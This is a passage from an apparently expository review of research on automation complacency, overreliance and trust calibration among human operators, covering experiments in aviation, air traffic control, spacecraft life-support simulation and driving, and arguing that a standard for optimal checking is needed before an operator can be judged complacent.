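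The detection counts are also weak evidence that the aid did no harm, because each group had only 20 people. At the second miss, 15 students with the aid and 16 without it noticed the pair. These counts are compatible both with no effect and with a true detection rate 30 percentage points lower among people using the aid.

Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students had tried hard because the instructions stressed their role as a backup. The layout of the task may matter more. To find the Xs, the students had to keep scanning the labels that also showed the altitudes, so they were already looking in the right place when the aid missed something. In the 1993 experiment, checking the gauges took attention away from other work. The two results are compatible if people check less only when checking competes with something else.

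### Rarer failures and experienced operators

Automation that misses one malfunction in eight is far too unreliable for an airline to buy, so in 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman ran an experiment in which the automation failed only once per session. People with several tasks were less likely to catch the failure than people who were only monitoring, and they caught it less often late in the session than early on. Competing tasks therefore impair monitoring even when failures are rare. The decline over time suggests that ordinary vigilance decrement also explains some of the misses.

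In 1999, Dick de Waard and co-workers studied complacency in a driving simulator in which automation controlled the car in a line of closely spaced vehicles. At the end of the drive, the automation failed to respond properly in an emergency, and drivers had to take over to keep a safe distance, but only about half did. A driver who failed to brake may have seen the danger and expected the car to deal with it, so this result does not separate poor monitoring from misplaced confidence in what the automation would do next.

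Professional experience does little to prevent complacency. Parasuraman and co-workers obtained much the same result with experienced pilots as with students, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if people learn to check less because they find nothing when they check, since more practice with automation that works would reinforce the habit.

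Taking the automation away for a while does seem to help. In another experiment from 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants take over the engine gauges from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of the task. After the automation resumed, these participants caught more of its failures than people who had used it throughout.

Complacency is also not simply a fault of people who like automation. In *Experimental Investigation of Relationship between Complacency and Tendency to Use Automation System*, Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues (2012) let 35 students choose, over 25 short trials, whether to steer a circle along a line themselves or let a program do it. The students then searched moving letters for an L among Ts while the program steered, and had to take over when it failed.

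The students who had preferred to steer by hand were slower to take over, but only when the failure was sudden and the letter search was busy. In that condition, the correlation between use of the program and reaction time was −0.49. There was no reliable relationship in the other three combinations of workload and type of failure. The typical reaction to a sudden failure took about one second, which is mild complacency if it is complacency at all. Maehigashi and colleagues suggested that people who prefer manual control find monitoring more of a strain. Their result is too narrow to establish that, but it counts against the assumption that the keenest users of automation are always the worst at monitoring it.

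### Where the controllers looked

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, came closer than the earlier experiments to distinguishing failures to look from failures to notice. They studied experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a plan in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in mainly to prevent conflicts. An automated aid warned the controllers when aircraft were on course to come too close to each other.

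When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and found the work less demanding. In another experiment, the aid failed to give correct warning of one conflict, and controllers were more likely to detect that conflict without the aid. Eye tracking showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less.

The controllers who missed the conflict had looked less at the radar, where the raw information was available. This is much better evidence of reduced monitoring than a missed failure alone, and it comes from professional controllers doing a task close to their own work. But the controllers were not randomly assigned to look less, so the difference could partly reflect something else about them, such as how well they coped with the traffic. The aid was also meant to let controllers look at the radar less. The lower workload that Metzger and Parasuraman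 counted as a benefit came partly from not having to search for every conflict by eye.

Eye movements can also mislead by suggesting that operators are paying attention when they aren't. People in the experiment by Duley and co-workers missed failures that were right in front of them. Maehigashi and colleagues call it fixation failure when the evidence is out of sight, and attention failure when it is in sight but the operator isn't attending to it. An eye tracker can detect only fixation failure.

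Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, described a case in which both probably played a part. Participants moved a simulated robotic arm between obstacles by hand, by hand with an orange line on the screen showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They had several hours of practice and six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh trial, the system had the wrong coordinates, and the path led into a table. The warning of nearby hazards also failed.

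The autopilot gave the best results while it worked and the worst when it failed. The orange line alone helped in normal trials and did little harm during the failure. Wickens and co-workers used the SEEV model of where people look to predict how late operators in each condition would check the display that revealed the error. The predictions correlated 0.97 with the rate of collisions and near misses. This is weak evidence because there were only three conditions, and three unrelated pairs of numbers would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about one time in six.

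People did worse than the model predicted from their scanning. According to Wickens, they were looking without paying attention.

### Is the first failure the worst?

Wickens holds that operators respond especially badly the first time automation fails, because they have never seen it fail. If so, most laboratory studies understate the danger, because their participants experience repeated failures, while a pilot may experience only one in a career.

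A first-failure effect is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Thackray and Touchstone's data show why it is hard to test. At the aid's first miss, the students with the aid took 28 seconds and the unaided students took 14. At the second miss, the times were 26 and 24 seconds. This looks like a first-failure effect, but the gap nearly closed mainly because the unaided students slowed down, probably through fatigue. The first miss may have taught the students with the aid to watch more closely, offsetting their own fatigue, or it may have taught them nothing.

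Each participant can also experience a first failure only once, so 50 observations require 50 people, each of whom must first spend hours using automation that works. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) further divided first failures into missing advice, which tests for complacency, and wrong advice, which tests whether people follow it.

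In another experiment that Wickens described, 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended that one aircraft climb into the path of another. Participants resolved far fewer conflicts on that trial than when the aid was right. The drop was much smaller for the half who had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes.

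The standard radar picture shows aircraft only from above. Controllers without the side view had to work out from numbers whether the climb was safe, and some may have failed because checking was hard, even if they were just as willing to check. A designer who blamed complacency for all of these misses would try to change the controllers' attitudes, when a better display would have prevented many of the errors.

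Wickens describes a wider pattern in which the more work automation takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the more harm it does when it is wrong. He compares this to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and co-workers supports the pattern across many experiments, although it found only a weak accompanying loss of situation awareness. Researchers still dispute whether the pattern holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that it did not appear among professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. Wickens, Onnasch and co-workers replied that the study had not been a proper test.

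### How reliable automation has to be

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon asked in 2007 how unreliable automation can be before people do better without it. They combined 35 results from 20 studies of automation that diagnoses problems, such as alarms, and plotted the gain or loss in performance against the automation's reliability. The fitted line crossed zero at about 70 per cent reliability, below which people tended to do worse with the automation than without it.

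*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) gives a similar threshold of around 75 per cent, or a sensitivity (d′) of 1.35. In his talk, Wickens notes that aids for detecting aircraft conflicts still help controllers at 70 to 80 per cent reliability.

The existence of a threshold is slightly odd, since an operator can simply ignore a worthless alarm. Performance can fall below the unaided level only if people depend too much on a poor aid or if dealing with it takes time. The 2007 paper reports that people may keep depending on automation below the threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it.

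Complacency is partly excusable when workload is high. Wickens and Dixon found that an aid's reliability affected performance more when people were busy, which suggests that busy people rely even on a poor aid to save effort for other tasks. They may do worse on the automated task but better overall.

The threshold depends on how well the operator would do alone, so it varies between jobs. Suppose half the cases are failures and both kinds of error are equally bad. An operator with a d′ of 2 is then right 84 per cent of the time and has little to gain from an aid that is right 75 per cent of the time. An operator with a d′ of 1 is right only 69 per cent of the time, so the same aid is more accurate than the operator.

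When failures are rare, a threshold of 70 per cent is not very informative, because even an alarm that never sounds would meet it. An engineer would need to know how many failures the alarm catches and how often it sounds when nothing has failed before applying the figure to a real plant.

### Complacency as something learned

By the end of the 1990s, researchers knew a good deal about when complacency occurs but had little theory of why. Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky offered one in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000). A connectionist model is a network of simple units whose behaviour depends on connection strengths that change with experience. If the network repeatedly receives the pattern for a faulty gauge while automation deals with the fault, it can learn not to respond to that pattern. When the automation later fails, this learned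 tendency interferes with responding to the fault.

Farrell and Lewandowsky showed that their model reproduces four experimental results. Monitoring gets worse under automation, it is worse when reliability is steady than when it varies, task difficulty matters, and periodically returning control to the operator restores performance. A learning account easily explains the last result, because manual work gives the operator practice in responding to the gauges.

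The model doesn't assume self-satisfaction or any attitude towards the automation. This answers part of Dekker's complaint, because it replaces a broad term with smaller parts whose behaviour anyone can calculate. But the model was built after the four results were known, so its fit to them is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been. Parasuraman and Manzey put more emphasis on attention. In their account, complacency and automation bias overlap, and both arise from the interaction of the person, the situation and the automation's characteristics. People who had only the gauges to watch monitored them almost perfectly, although they too had every opportunity to learn that the automation usually dealt with faults. This favours a large role for attention. Learning and attention may well work together, with people learning which part of the screen they can leave unwatched.

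### The missing standard

The researchers in these experiments never stated how much checking would have been enough. They compared one group with another, which shows that people check less, or notice less, under some conditions than under others, but not which group was wrong. The people who caught 82 per cent of failures in 1993 may have checked about the right amount while the others were complacent, or they may have neglected their tracking and fuel tasks to watch gauges that mattered less, while the others checked about the right amount. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection, and Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson later repeated the 1993 task with an eye tracker.

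A made-up version of the task shows why the missing standard matters. Suppose the gauges go wrong 25 times in ten minutes, and each fault stays visible for ten seconds. Automation that is 88 per cent reliable misses three of these faults, and automation that is 56 per cent reliable misses 11. To catch every fault the automation misses, a person has to look every ten seconds, or 60 times in all. That is 20 looks per fault caught with the more reliable automation and between five and six with the less reliable.

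Suppose that missing a fault is as bad as having to look ten times, so that an operator with the worse automation should look every ten seconds and one with the better automation should not look at all. If both look every 30 seconds, each catches a third of the faults that the automation misses, almost exactly the rate that made the 1993 experiment famous. Yet the operator with the worse automation is complacent, because they look too rarely, while the other is too sceptical, because they don't need to look.

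## Complacent, well-calibrated or sceptical: comparing checks with a standard

Both verdicts in that example depend on a standard for how often each operator should have looked. Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that nobody can show that an operator is complacent without such a standard. Moray developed the argument further in 2003.

People can attend closely to only about one source of information at a time, so an operator who looks at one system neglects the others. An operator who divides attention well therefore looks less often at systems that change slowly or rarely fail. But longer gaps between looks make it more likely that a failure will do its damage before the operator looks again. Even the best possible routine will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove that the routine was poor. Only a record showing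 that the operator looked less often than the best routine requires would prove that.

The argument is sound, but it is a weaker defence of an operator who has little else to do. If the people in the 1993 experiment who had only the gauges to watch had missed many failures, that would have been good evidence of poor monitoring. The argument also applies to success, since an operator who catches every failure may have been lucky.

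Moray divided monitoring into three classes. Complacent operators check less often than the standard requires, and sceptical operators check more often. Operators who check at the standard rate are "eutactic", from the Greek for "well ordered", or well-calibrated in plainer English. (Some papers print "eutectic", which is a term from metallurgy.)

The classes describe how someone monitors a particular system, so the same person can belong to all three. The best intervals between checks for systems A, B and C were 1, 3.2 and 10 hours. An operator who checks each system every 3.2 hours is complacent about A, well-calibrated about B and sceptical about C.

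Moray and Inagaki also objected to calling operators complacent, because "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". An operator may check a display less often than the standard requires because it is behind a curtain, as the GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* was. Moving the display would then help more than reprimanding the operator.

Parasuraman and Manzey accepted in their 2010 review that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency and that researchers need a standard. But they doubted that the sampling theorem, which Moray had used, could provide one outside the laboratory. An experimenter chooses the bandwidth of a laboratory dial, but few real systems have a known bandwidth. This is a good objection to the theorem, but researchers still need a standard. They can use one based on costs and failure rates instead, although they then have to estimate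 those numbers.

### Three operators and the same failure

System C, which fails once in 10,000 hours, shows how the classes work. As before, a check costs 1 unit and an unnoticed failure does 200 units of harm an hour. Three operators check C at different intervals:

| Operator | Hours between checks | Cost of checks per hour | Expected harm per hour | Total per hour | Chance of finding a failure within 30 minutes |
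|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacent | 30 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.7% |
| Well-calibrated | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Sceptical | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 50% |

Suppose all three check C at noon, it fails at 12:05, and the damage becomes obvious elsewhere in the plant at 12:35. None of them has looked at C since noon, so all three have missed the failure, and an investigator who knows only this can't tell them apart.

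Half an hour after a failure, the complacent operator has still not found it in 98.3 per cent of cases, and the well-calibrated operator in 95 per cent. An investigator would need to see about 200 failures to distinguish these rates with reasonable confidence, which would take more than 200 years of continuous running.

How long a failure lasts reveals more than whether the operator missed it. An operator who checks every ten hours would catch a failure before it lasted 20, whereas two-thirds of failures under the complacent operator last longer than ten hours. But the investigator still has to wait more than a year, on average, for C to fail once.

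A record of checks gives the answer much sooner. In 300 hours, or less than two weeks, the three operators make about 10, 30 and 300 checks. These numbers are far enough apart to identify the operators even if their checks are irregular. C has only a 3 per cent chance of failing in that time, so a manager could correct a poor routine before it did any harm.

The record also shows when an operator checks too often, which is usually hard to see from failures alone. The sceptical operator's routine takes about three times as much effort as the complacent operator's, but the sceptical operator finds failures soonest and so looks best in any inquiry. A company that judges its operators by missed failures will therefore reward the routine that takes the most effort.

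The well-calibrated class should cover a wide range of checking intervals, because halving or doubling the best interval adds only 25 per cent to the total cost, and no one can estimate the cost of a failure that precisely. It would be unreasonable, for example, to call an operator complacent for checking C every 12 hours.

### When extra checking is healthy

The standard for C assumes that everyone knows its failure rate. Suppose instead that the operator has a new system and thinks it equally likely to be as unreliable as A or as reliable as C. Averaging the best intervals for A and C gives 5.5 hours, which is far too long.

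Expected harm is proportional to the failure rate, so the operator should use the average of the two rates. The average of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 200, for which the square-root rule gives an interval of 1.4 hours. If the system turns out to be like A, the total loss with this interval is only 6 per cent higher than with the best one. If it turns out to be like C, the operator wastes about 0.5 units an hour on unnecessary checks. Checking every ten hours instead would waste 8.1 units an hour if the system were like A.

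Even a slight suspicion that the system is unreliable therefore justifies extra checks. If the operator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is like A, the best interval between checks is three hours. At 1 per cent, it is seven hours, still shorter than the ten hours that would be best for C.

A fair standard has to use the information that the operator had at the time. Someone who later learned that the system was like C might call the operator who checked every 1.4 hours sceptical, since that is seven times as often as necessary. But the operator could not have known this, and the routine was the best one given what they did know.

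The operator should also check less as evidence accumulates. If the system is like A, it will probably fail within a few hundred hours, so each hour without a failure makes it more likely to be like C. For an operator who starts with even odds, the best interval changes as follows:

| Hours without a failure | Chance that the system is like A | Best interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.4 hours |
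| 100 | 27% | 1.9 hours |
| 300 | 5% | 4.1 hours |
| 500 | 0.7% | 7.7 hours |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 10 hours |

This operator has checked at the best rate throughout, even though that means checking only a seventh as often after 1,000 hours as at the start. On a plot of checks over time, people often take a steady decline like this for growing complacency.

Real operators seldom have just two possibilities to choose between. If they have no idea what the failure rate is, they can use the rule of three. The chance that a system with failure rate r runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, an operator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/n. A system that has run for 300 hours without failing could still plausibly fail once every 100 hours on average. The rule also applies to individual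 outputs, so 300 correct outputs in a row are compatible with an error rate of 1 per cent.

An operator who plans for the worst plausible failure rate can put 3/n into the square-root rule. With the costs used for A, B and C, this gives an interval of √(n/300) hours. The operator checks every hour after 300 hours without a failure, every 3.2 hours after 3,000 and every ten hours after 30,000. Doubling the interval therefore requires a failure-free record four times as long. A record of 30,000 hours takes nearly three and a half years of continuous running, and C would have only a 5 per cent chance of running that long without a failure. Most operators of a system like C will therefore see it fail before the rule justifies checking only every ten hours.

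This policy is cautious. If the true failure rate is 1/n, a third of the upper limit, planning for the limit means checking about 1.7 times as often as necessary, but that raises the total cost by only 15 per cent.

Short records prove almost nothing. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch describes a near miss near Doncaster in 2015 involving a team of track workers. They had walked back from their work site earlier that day without having trains stopped and had met no trouble, so they assumed that they could do the same after lunch. They later agreed that complacency was a factor. By the same 95 per cent test, one safe walk is compatible with up to a 95 per cent chance of trouble on the next. (The rule of three is inaccurate for very small numbers, so this figure comes from the exact calculation.)

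Operators also have to count only the hours that their checks cover. If a failure lasts until someone finds it, one check that finds nothing wrong covers all the time since the previous check. But at the waterworks, a wrong dose from the chlorine doser leaves the holding tank after four hours, so an operator who checks the tank once a day learns about only four of every 24 hours. After a year, this operator may believe that the doser has run for 8,760 hours without a failure but has evidence for only 1,460. Replacing the doser or its software sets the count back to zero.

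### A standard for the engine gauges

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson applied a standard to the 1993 task. They had already repeated the experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker. The automation missed either two or seven of the 16 gauge malfunctions in each ten-minute block. This number was constant for some people and changed from block to block for others. People had ten seconds to notice each malfunction that the automation missed. As in 1993, those for whom the number was constant caught the smallest share. The eye tracker showed that they also looked at the gauges less than the others.

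To find out how often people should have looked, the researchers gave each of the three tasks a cost between 0 and 1. The cost of the gauge task was the share of automation failures that a person missed. For the tracking task, it was the share of time that the aircraft spent outside its box, and for the fuel task, the share of time that the fuel was outside its limits. If x, y and z are the numbers of looks per second at the gauges, the tracking display and the fuel display, the best routine has the lowest value of

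gauge cost(x) + tracking cost(y) + fuel cost(z)

with x + y + z no greater than 1, because the researchers assumed that each look takes one second. They measured how each cost falls with more looks by having people look at one display in time with a metronome.

The best routine was almost identical for the two levels of reliability: look at the tracking display every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. By this standard, more reliable automation doesn't justify looking at the gauges less often, which seems to contradict Moray and Inagaki.

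The result follows from the model's penalty, which is the share of failures missed, so missing both of two failures is as bad as missing all seven of seven. If each missed failure carried a fixed penalty instead, as in the made-up version of this task, checking would be worth less when the automation was more reliable. The researchers had told participants that the three tasks were equally important, but that instruction doesn't settle which penalty is right.

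The people with constantly reliable automation fell well short of the standard for checking the gauges, while those with varying automation did not differ significantly from it. But the first group's monitoring became less efficient over the first three blocks and then improved, and by the eighth block it was about as efficient as everyone else's. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this was evidence against complacency, because researchers expect complacency to grow as people spend more time with reliable automation.

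That conclusion goes too far. If complacency means checking less than the standard requires, the group was complacent in the early blocks, even though it improved later. The improvement suggests that complacency doesn't always grow with experience, but this is uncertain because each group had only about six people and the overall change across blocks was not quite statistically significant.

People also couldn't have fully met the standard, because it assumes that they never look away from the screen, and they had to look at the keyboard to control the fuel pumps. The researchers therefore called it a reference for comparing routines, not a target. All the groups looked at the tracking display less and the fuel display more than the model recommended.

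The reliable group still caught fewer failures even after its routine had become as efficient as the others'. Looking too rarely can't easily explain this remaining gap. Perhaps these people looked at the wrong moments or took in less when they looked, which a count of looks would not show.

They also had less encouragement to keep looking. Someone who looks at the gauges every 4.3 seconds makes about 140 looks in ten minutes, which is 20 looks per failure with the less reliable automation and 70 with the more reliable automation. Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that less reliable automation might therefore keep people checking more efficiently. They also pointed out that someone following the best routine could catch almost all of the malfunctions without any automation. The task is therefore an odd test of how people use automation, because real plants usually install it when people can't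 do everything themselves.

### Counting the readings that people open

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin used a task called AutoCAMS, in which checks are easier to record. It simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. When something goes wrong, an alarm sounds and an automated aid names the cause, such as a blocked valve or a faulty sensor. The participant then sends a repair order. The tank levels, gas flows and graphs that would confirm the diagnosis are hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each stays visible for ten seconds. This lets the computer log every reading the participant opens.

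*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) based its standard on an analysis of which readings a person needs to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. Simple faults needed two readings, and harder ones needed three or four. The hardest needed two readings and two actions on the controls, to distinguish between two possible causes. A participant's score was the share of these steps they completed before sending the repair order. The alarm signalled when to check, so the score measures how thoroughly participants checked rather than how often they looked.

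Of the 56 engineering students in the first experiment, 42 had one of three versions of the aid and 14 had none. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. While it was right, the students completed 93.5 per cent of the necessary steps on average, and this share did not fall over time. They opened fewer of the useful but non-essential readings as time went on. The students were learning which readings they could safely skip, but without the standard this decline would have looked like complacency.

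The students checked less when checking took more effort, completing 97.6 per cent of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1 per cent for the hardest. One version of the aid also carried out the repair once the student approved it, and students with this version were the most likely to leave out the extra control actions for the hardest faults.

When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it, which researchers call a commission error. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard to identify. Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other 11 sent the wrong repair order even though they had opened all the necessary readings, so by this standard they had not been complacent.

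The students who noticed the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who made the error kept to their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the second group still opened the readings out of habit but had stopped paying attention to what they showed.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested this suspicion by stopping the simulation as soon as students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asking what they had seen. Of 88 students, 11 accepted the diagnosis. Six of these had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Four had opened all the readings but could not report them correctly, and three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the flow had been much too low. The remaining student had seen the contradiction, remembered it and followed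 the aid anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four could not recall all the readings they had needed.

Small as these numbers are, they suggest that most people who check everything and still make the error do so because they aren't attending. Very few seem to weigh the evidence and decide that the aid knows better. The share of errors that followed a full check varied widely between experiments:

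| Experiment | People given a wrong diagnosis by an aid | Followed it | Had opened everything needed, among those who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | about a fifth |
| Manzey and colleagues | 42 | 18 | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 | 11 | 5 |

The first row comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), the study in which people checked least. On average, they opened only about 60 per cent of the necessary readings. While the aid was still right, the people who later rejected its wrong diagnosis opened 89 per cent of the readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who later followed it.

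### What people learn from a failure

That experiment mainly tested whether experiencing failures makes people more careful. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail, but only half of the participants saw it fail in training, when it gave no alarm for two of ten faults. In the main session, the aid worked for nine faults and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Among participants who had only been warned, 80 per cent missed the tenth fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid fail in training.

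Three faults later, the aid again failed to sound an alarm. This time, 22 per cent of the people who had only received the warning missed the fault, about the same as the 18 per cent in the other group. They seem to have learned something from experiencing one real failure that they had not learned from the warning.

However, experiencing missing alarms increased only one kind of checking. People who had experienced them opened more readings during quiet periods, about 19 a minute compared with 14, but checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more during quiet periods.

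The researchers took the low rate of checking in quiet periods as a sign of complacency, but they had no standard for how many readings a person should open each minute when there is no alarm. They knew only which readings a person needs to confirm a diagnosis. The group that opened 14 readings a minute missed more than the group that opened 19, but that doesn't show whether 14 was too few or 19 was enough.

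Reichenbach and colleagues looked at how long the effect of a failure lasts. Half of their students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. Of the students without an early failure, 20.4 per cent followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 per cent of those with one. In the longer sessions, students with an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0 per cent. This difference lasted for the whole session, even though the early-failure group's trust in the aid slowly recovered.

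This lasting caution may be reasonable, because a student who has seen one wrong diagnosis in 21 has good reason to expect more. A student who has seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row has less reason to expect errors, but by the rule of three the aid could still be wrong up to 15 per cent of the time.

The experiment gave no sign that a longer run of correct diagnoses makes people more careless. Among students who had not experienced an early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference is too small to show that experience helped, but most accounts of complacency would predict a difference in the opposite direction.

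### The price of checking everything

The AutoCAMS standard specifies how to confirm a diagnosis beyond doubt, but not whether doing so is worth the effort. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to identify complacency in Moray's sense, because his standard is the best use of limited attention. By that standard, a person who always confirms everything might be sceptical.

Suppose that opening and understanding a reading takes four seconds, so a full check of four readings takes 16 seconds. A wrong repair order wastes the 60 seconds that a repair takes, during which the person has to control the gas supply by hand. If this is the only loss, a full check is worthwhile only when the aid is wrong more than about once in four diagnoses. In the 2012 experiment it was wrong once in 19, so accepting every diagnosis would waste about three seconds on average, compared with 16 for checking. On these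 assumptions, the students who opened everything were too sceptical, and those who skipped readings were closer to the best routine.

The conclusion reverses if a wrong repair endangers the crew. With one wrong diagnosis in 19, a full check becomes worthwhile once a wrong repair is as bad as losing about five minutes. The students also couldn't know how often the aid would fail. After 18 correct diagnoses, the rule of three allows an error rate of up to 17 per cent. A student who planned for that rate should check fully if a wrong repair is as bad as losing a little over a minute and a half. Bad air in a spacecraft could easily be worse than that, but the experiment did not quantify that harm.

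The score also gives every necessary reading the same weight, although the first is usually the most informative. Suppose the aid is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the first of two readings would expose 80 per cent of its mistakes. If that reading agrees with the aid, the chance of a wrong diagnosis falls to about 1 per cent. The second reading takes as long as the first but can expose only a quarter as many mistakes. A busy operator may be right to stop after one reading, but would score only 50 per cent.

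The researchers had reason to expect full checks because they had told participants to confirm each diagnosis before sending a repair order. A participant who skipped a reading was ignoring that instruction, whether or not it was sensible. Employers often give similar instructions without allowing time to follow them. If a nurse has 20 minutes for work that takes 40 with every check, the nurse has to skip some. An investigator who compares the nurse's checks with the written rule after an accident will find too few, but would have found the same on days when nothing went wrong.

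## Trust and overtrust: questionnaires, gaze and behaviour

Trust is an attitude, but a record of checks shows only what people did. A nurse who has little faith in the equipment may still skip checks for lack of time, and two people who check equally often may expect very different things of the same machine.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. An operator who is almost certain that a pump controller will work isn't overtrusting it if the controller fails once in a century. To detect overtrust, a researcher has to compare the operator's expectations, measured with a questionnaire for example, with the system's performance, taken from a source such as a maintenance log.

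### Trust that matches performance

The psychologist Bonnie Muir described well-placed trust as "calibrated" in 1987. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) call trust calibrated when it corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities and actual performance. Lee and See draw this as a graph with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below it.

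The diagonal makes sense only if both axes use the same units, and in most studies they don't. If someone rates their trust at 6 out of 7 and the system is 99.9 per cent reliable, nobody can say whether 6 is too high. A researcher can show that ratings rose during a session, or that one group's ratings were higher than another's, but neither result shows that anyone trusted the system too much.

Lee and See describe two more ways trust can match a system poorly even if it is right on average. One is poor resolution, where trust hardly changes even when capability changes a lot. System A fails 100 times as often as system C, so someone who trusts A, B and C about equally has poor resolution.

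The other is low specificity, which means trusting a whole system equally even though it is less reliable in some parts or conditions. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had good reason to trust the GPS receiver to find their position after three years of service, but much weaker reason to trust the autopilot's alarm to warn them when the receiver stopped finding it. A single rating of their trust in "the GPS" would have combined their trust in the receiver with their trust in the alarm.

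Conditions can matter just as much. Suppose a car steers itself correctly through 99 per cent of bends on dry roads but only 80 per cent in snow, and one bend in 20 is snowy. It succeeds on 98 per cent of bends overall. A driver who expects 98 per cent everywhere is right on average but slightly too suspicious on dry roads. In snow, the same driver expects the car to fail on one bend in 50, but it fails on one in five.

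Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, want researchers to measure a driver's experience by the variety of situations met rather than by hours or kilometres. They describe a study by Beggiato and co-workers in which 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth. The drivers had read about the system's limits in the manual, but people tend to forget limits they never meet on the road. Their steady trust may have suited that route well, but it is little evidence of whether they would have been right to trust the system on another.

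### A wrong belief and a wrong choice

Toshiyuki Inagaki, who had argued alongside Neville Moray that complacency must be judged against a standard, later distinguished overtrust from overreliance. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, treats overtrust as a wrong diagnosis, in which a driver concludes that a system is trustworthy when it isn't. Overreliance is a wrong choice of action, in which the driver relies on the system because of that misplaced trust. Inagaki and Itoh (2013) developed this distinction into a framework that has separate questions about the driver's diagnosis and choice of action.

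Drivers can misjudge an automated system in several ways. Different drivers may assume that cruise control will cope with anything because it has coped so far, see no need to read the manual, or suppose that there must be a good reason when the car does something odd. Mistakes also depend on how often drivers see a system work. They see cruise control working every day, but most will rarely or never see automatic emergency braking.

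Whether a driver who overtrusts a system also relies on it too much depends on what the driver gains by relying on it and how much time the driver has to step in. Cruise control lets a driver relax or think about the route, and usually leaves time to take over. Emergency braking lasts a few seconds, which is too short for a driver to do anything else useful or to correct the system. Inagaki therefore doubts that drivers would rely too much on emergency braking, even if they overtrusted it.

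This argument is convincing while the brakes are acting, but not for the driving beforehand. A driver who believes that the car will brake for any obstacle may read messages on a quiet road, and benefits from doing so long before any emergency. Japanese regulators had a similar concern, that drivers would stop paying attention to the traffic.

An operator can rely on a system while distrusting it. For example, an operator might think that system B fails once in 100 hours, when it really fails once in 1,000. A fire breaks out elsewhere in the plant, the operator leaves B unchecked for ten hours, and B fails. By Inagaki's definition this can't be overreliance, because overreliance has to rest on overtrust. If overreliance instead means depending on a system when checking it would have been better, the answer depends on whether the fire mattered more than the check. Under either definition,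 teaching the operator to be more suspicious of B wouldn't help.

In the other case, an operator is sure that B never fails but checks it every three hours because the company's rules require it. This is overtrust without overreliance, and the operator will find failures as fast as a colleague with accurate expectations, provided that they pay attention to what they see. The overtrust becomes dangerous when the company drops the rule or a busy night makes it hard to follow. Asking the operator might reveal this risk in advance, which a log of checks would not.

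Inagaki's distinction is useful, but the first case is a good reason to treat overtrust as one possible cause of overreliance rather than as part of its definition. Other possible causes are workload, poor displays and bad instructions.

### Asking people how often the system will fail

A researcher can measure expectation and performance in the same units by asking operators how many failures they expect. For example, the researcher might ask how many times system B will fail without an alarm in the next 10,000 hours. A count is better than a percentage because reliabilities of 99.9 and 99.99 per cent look almost the same, although the first means ten times as many failures.

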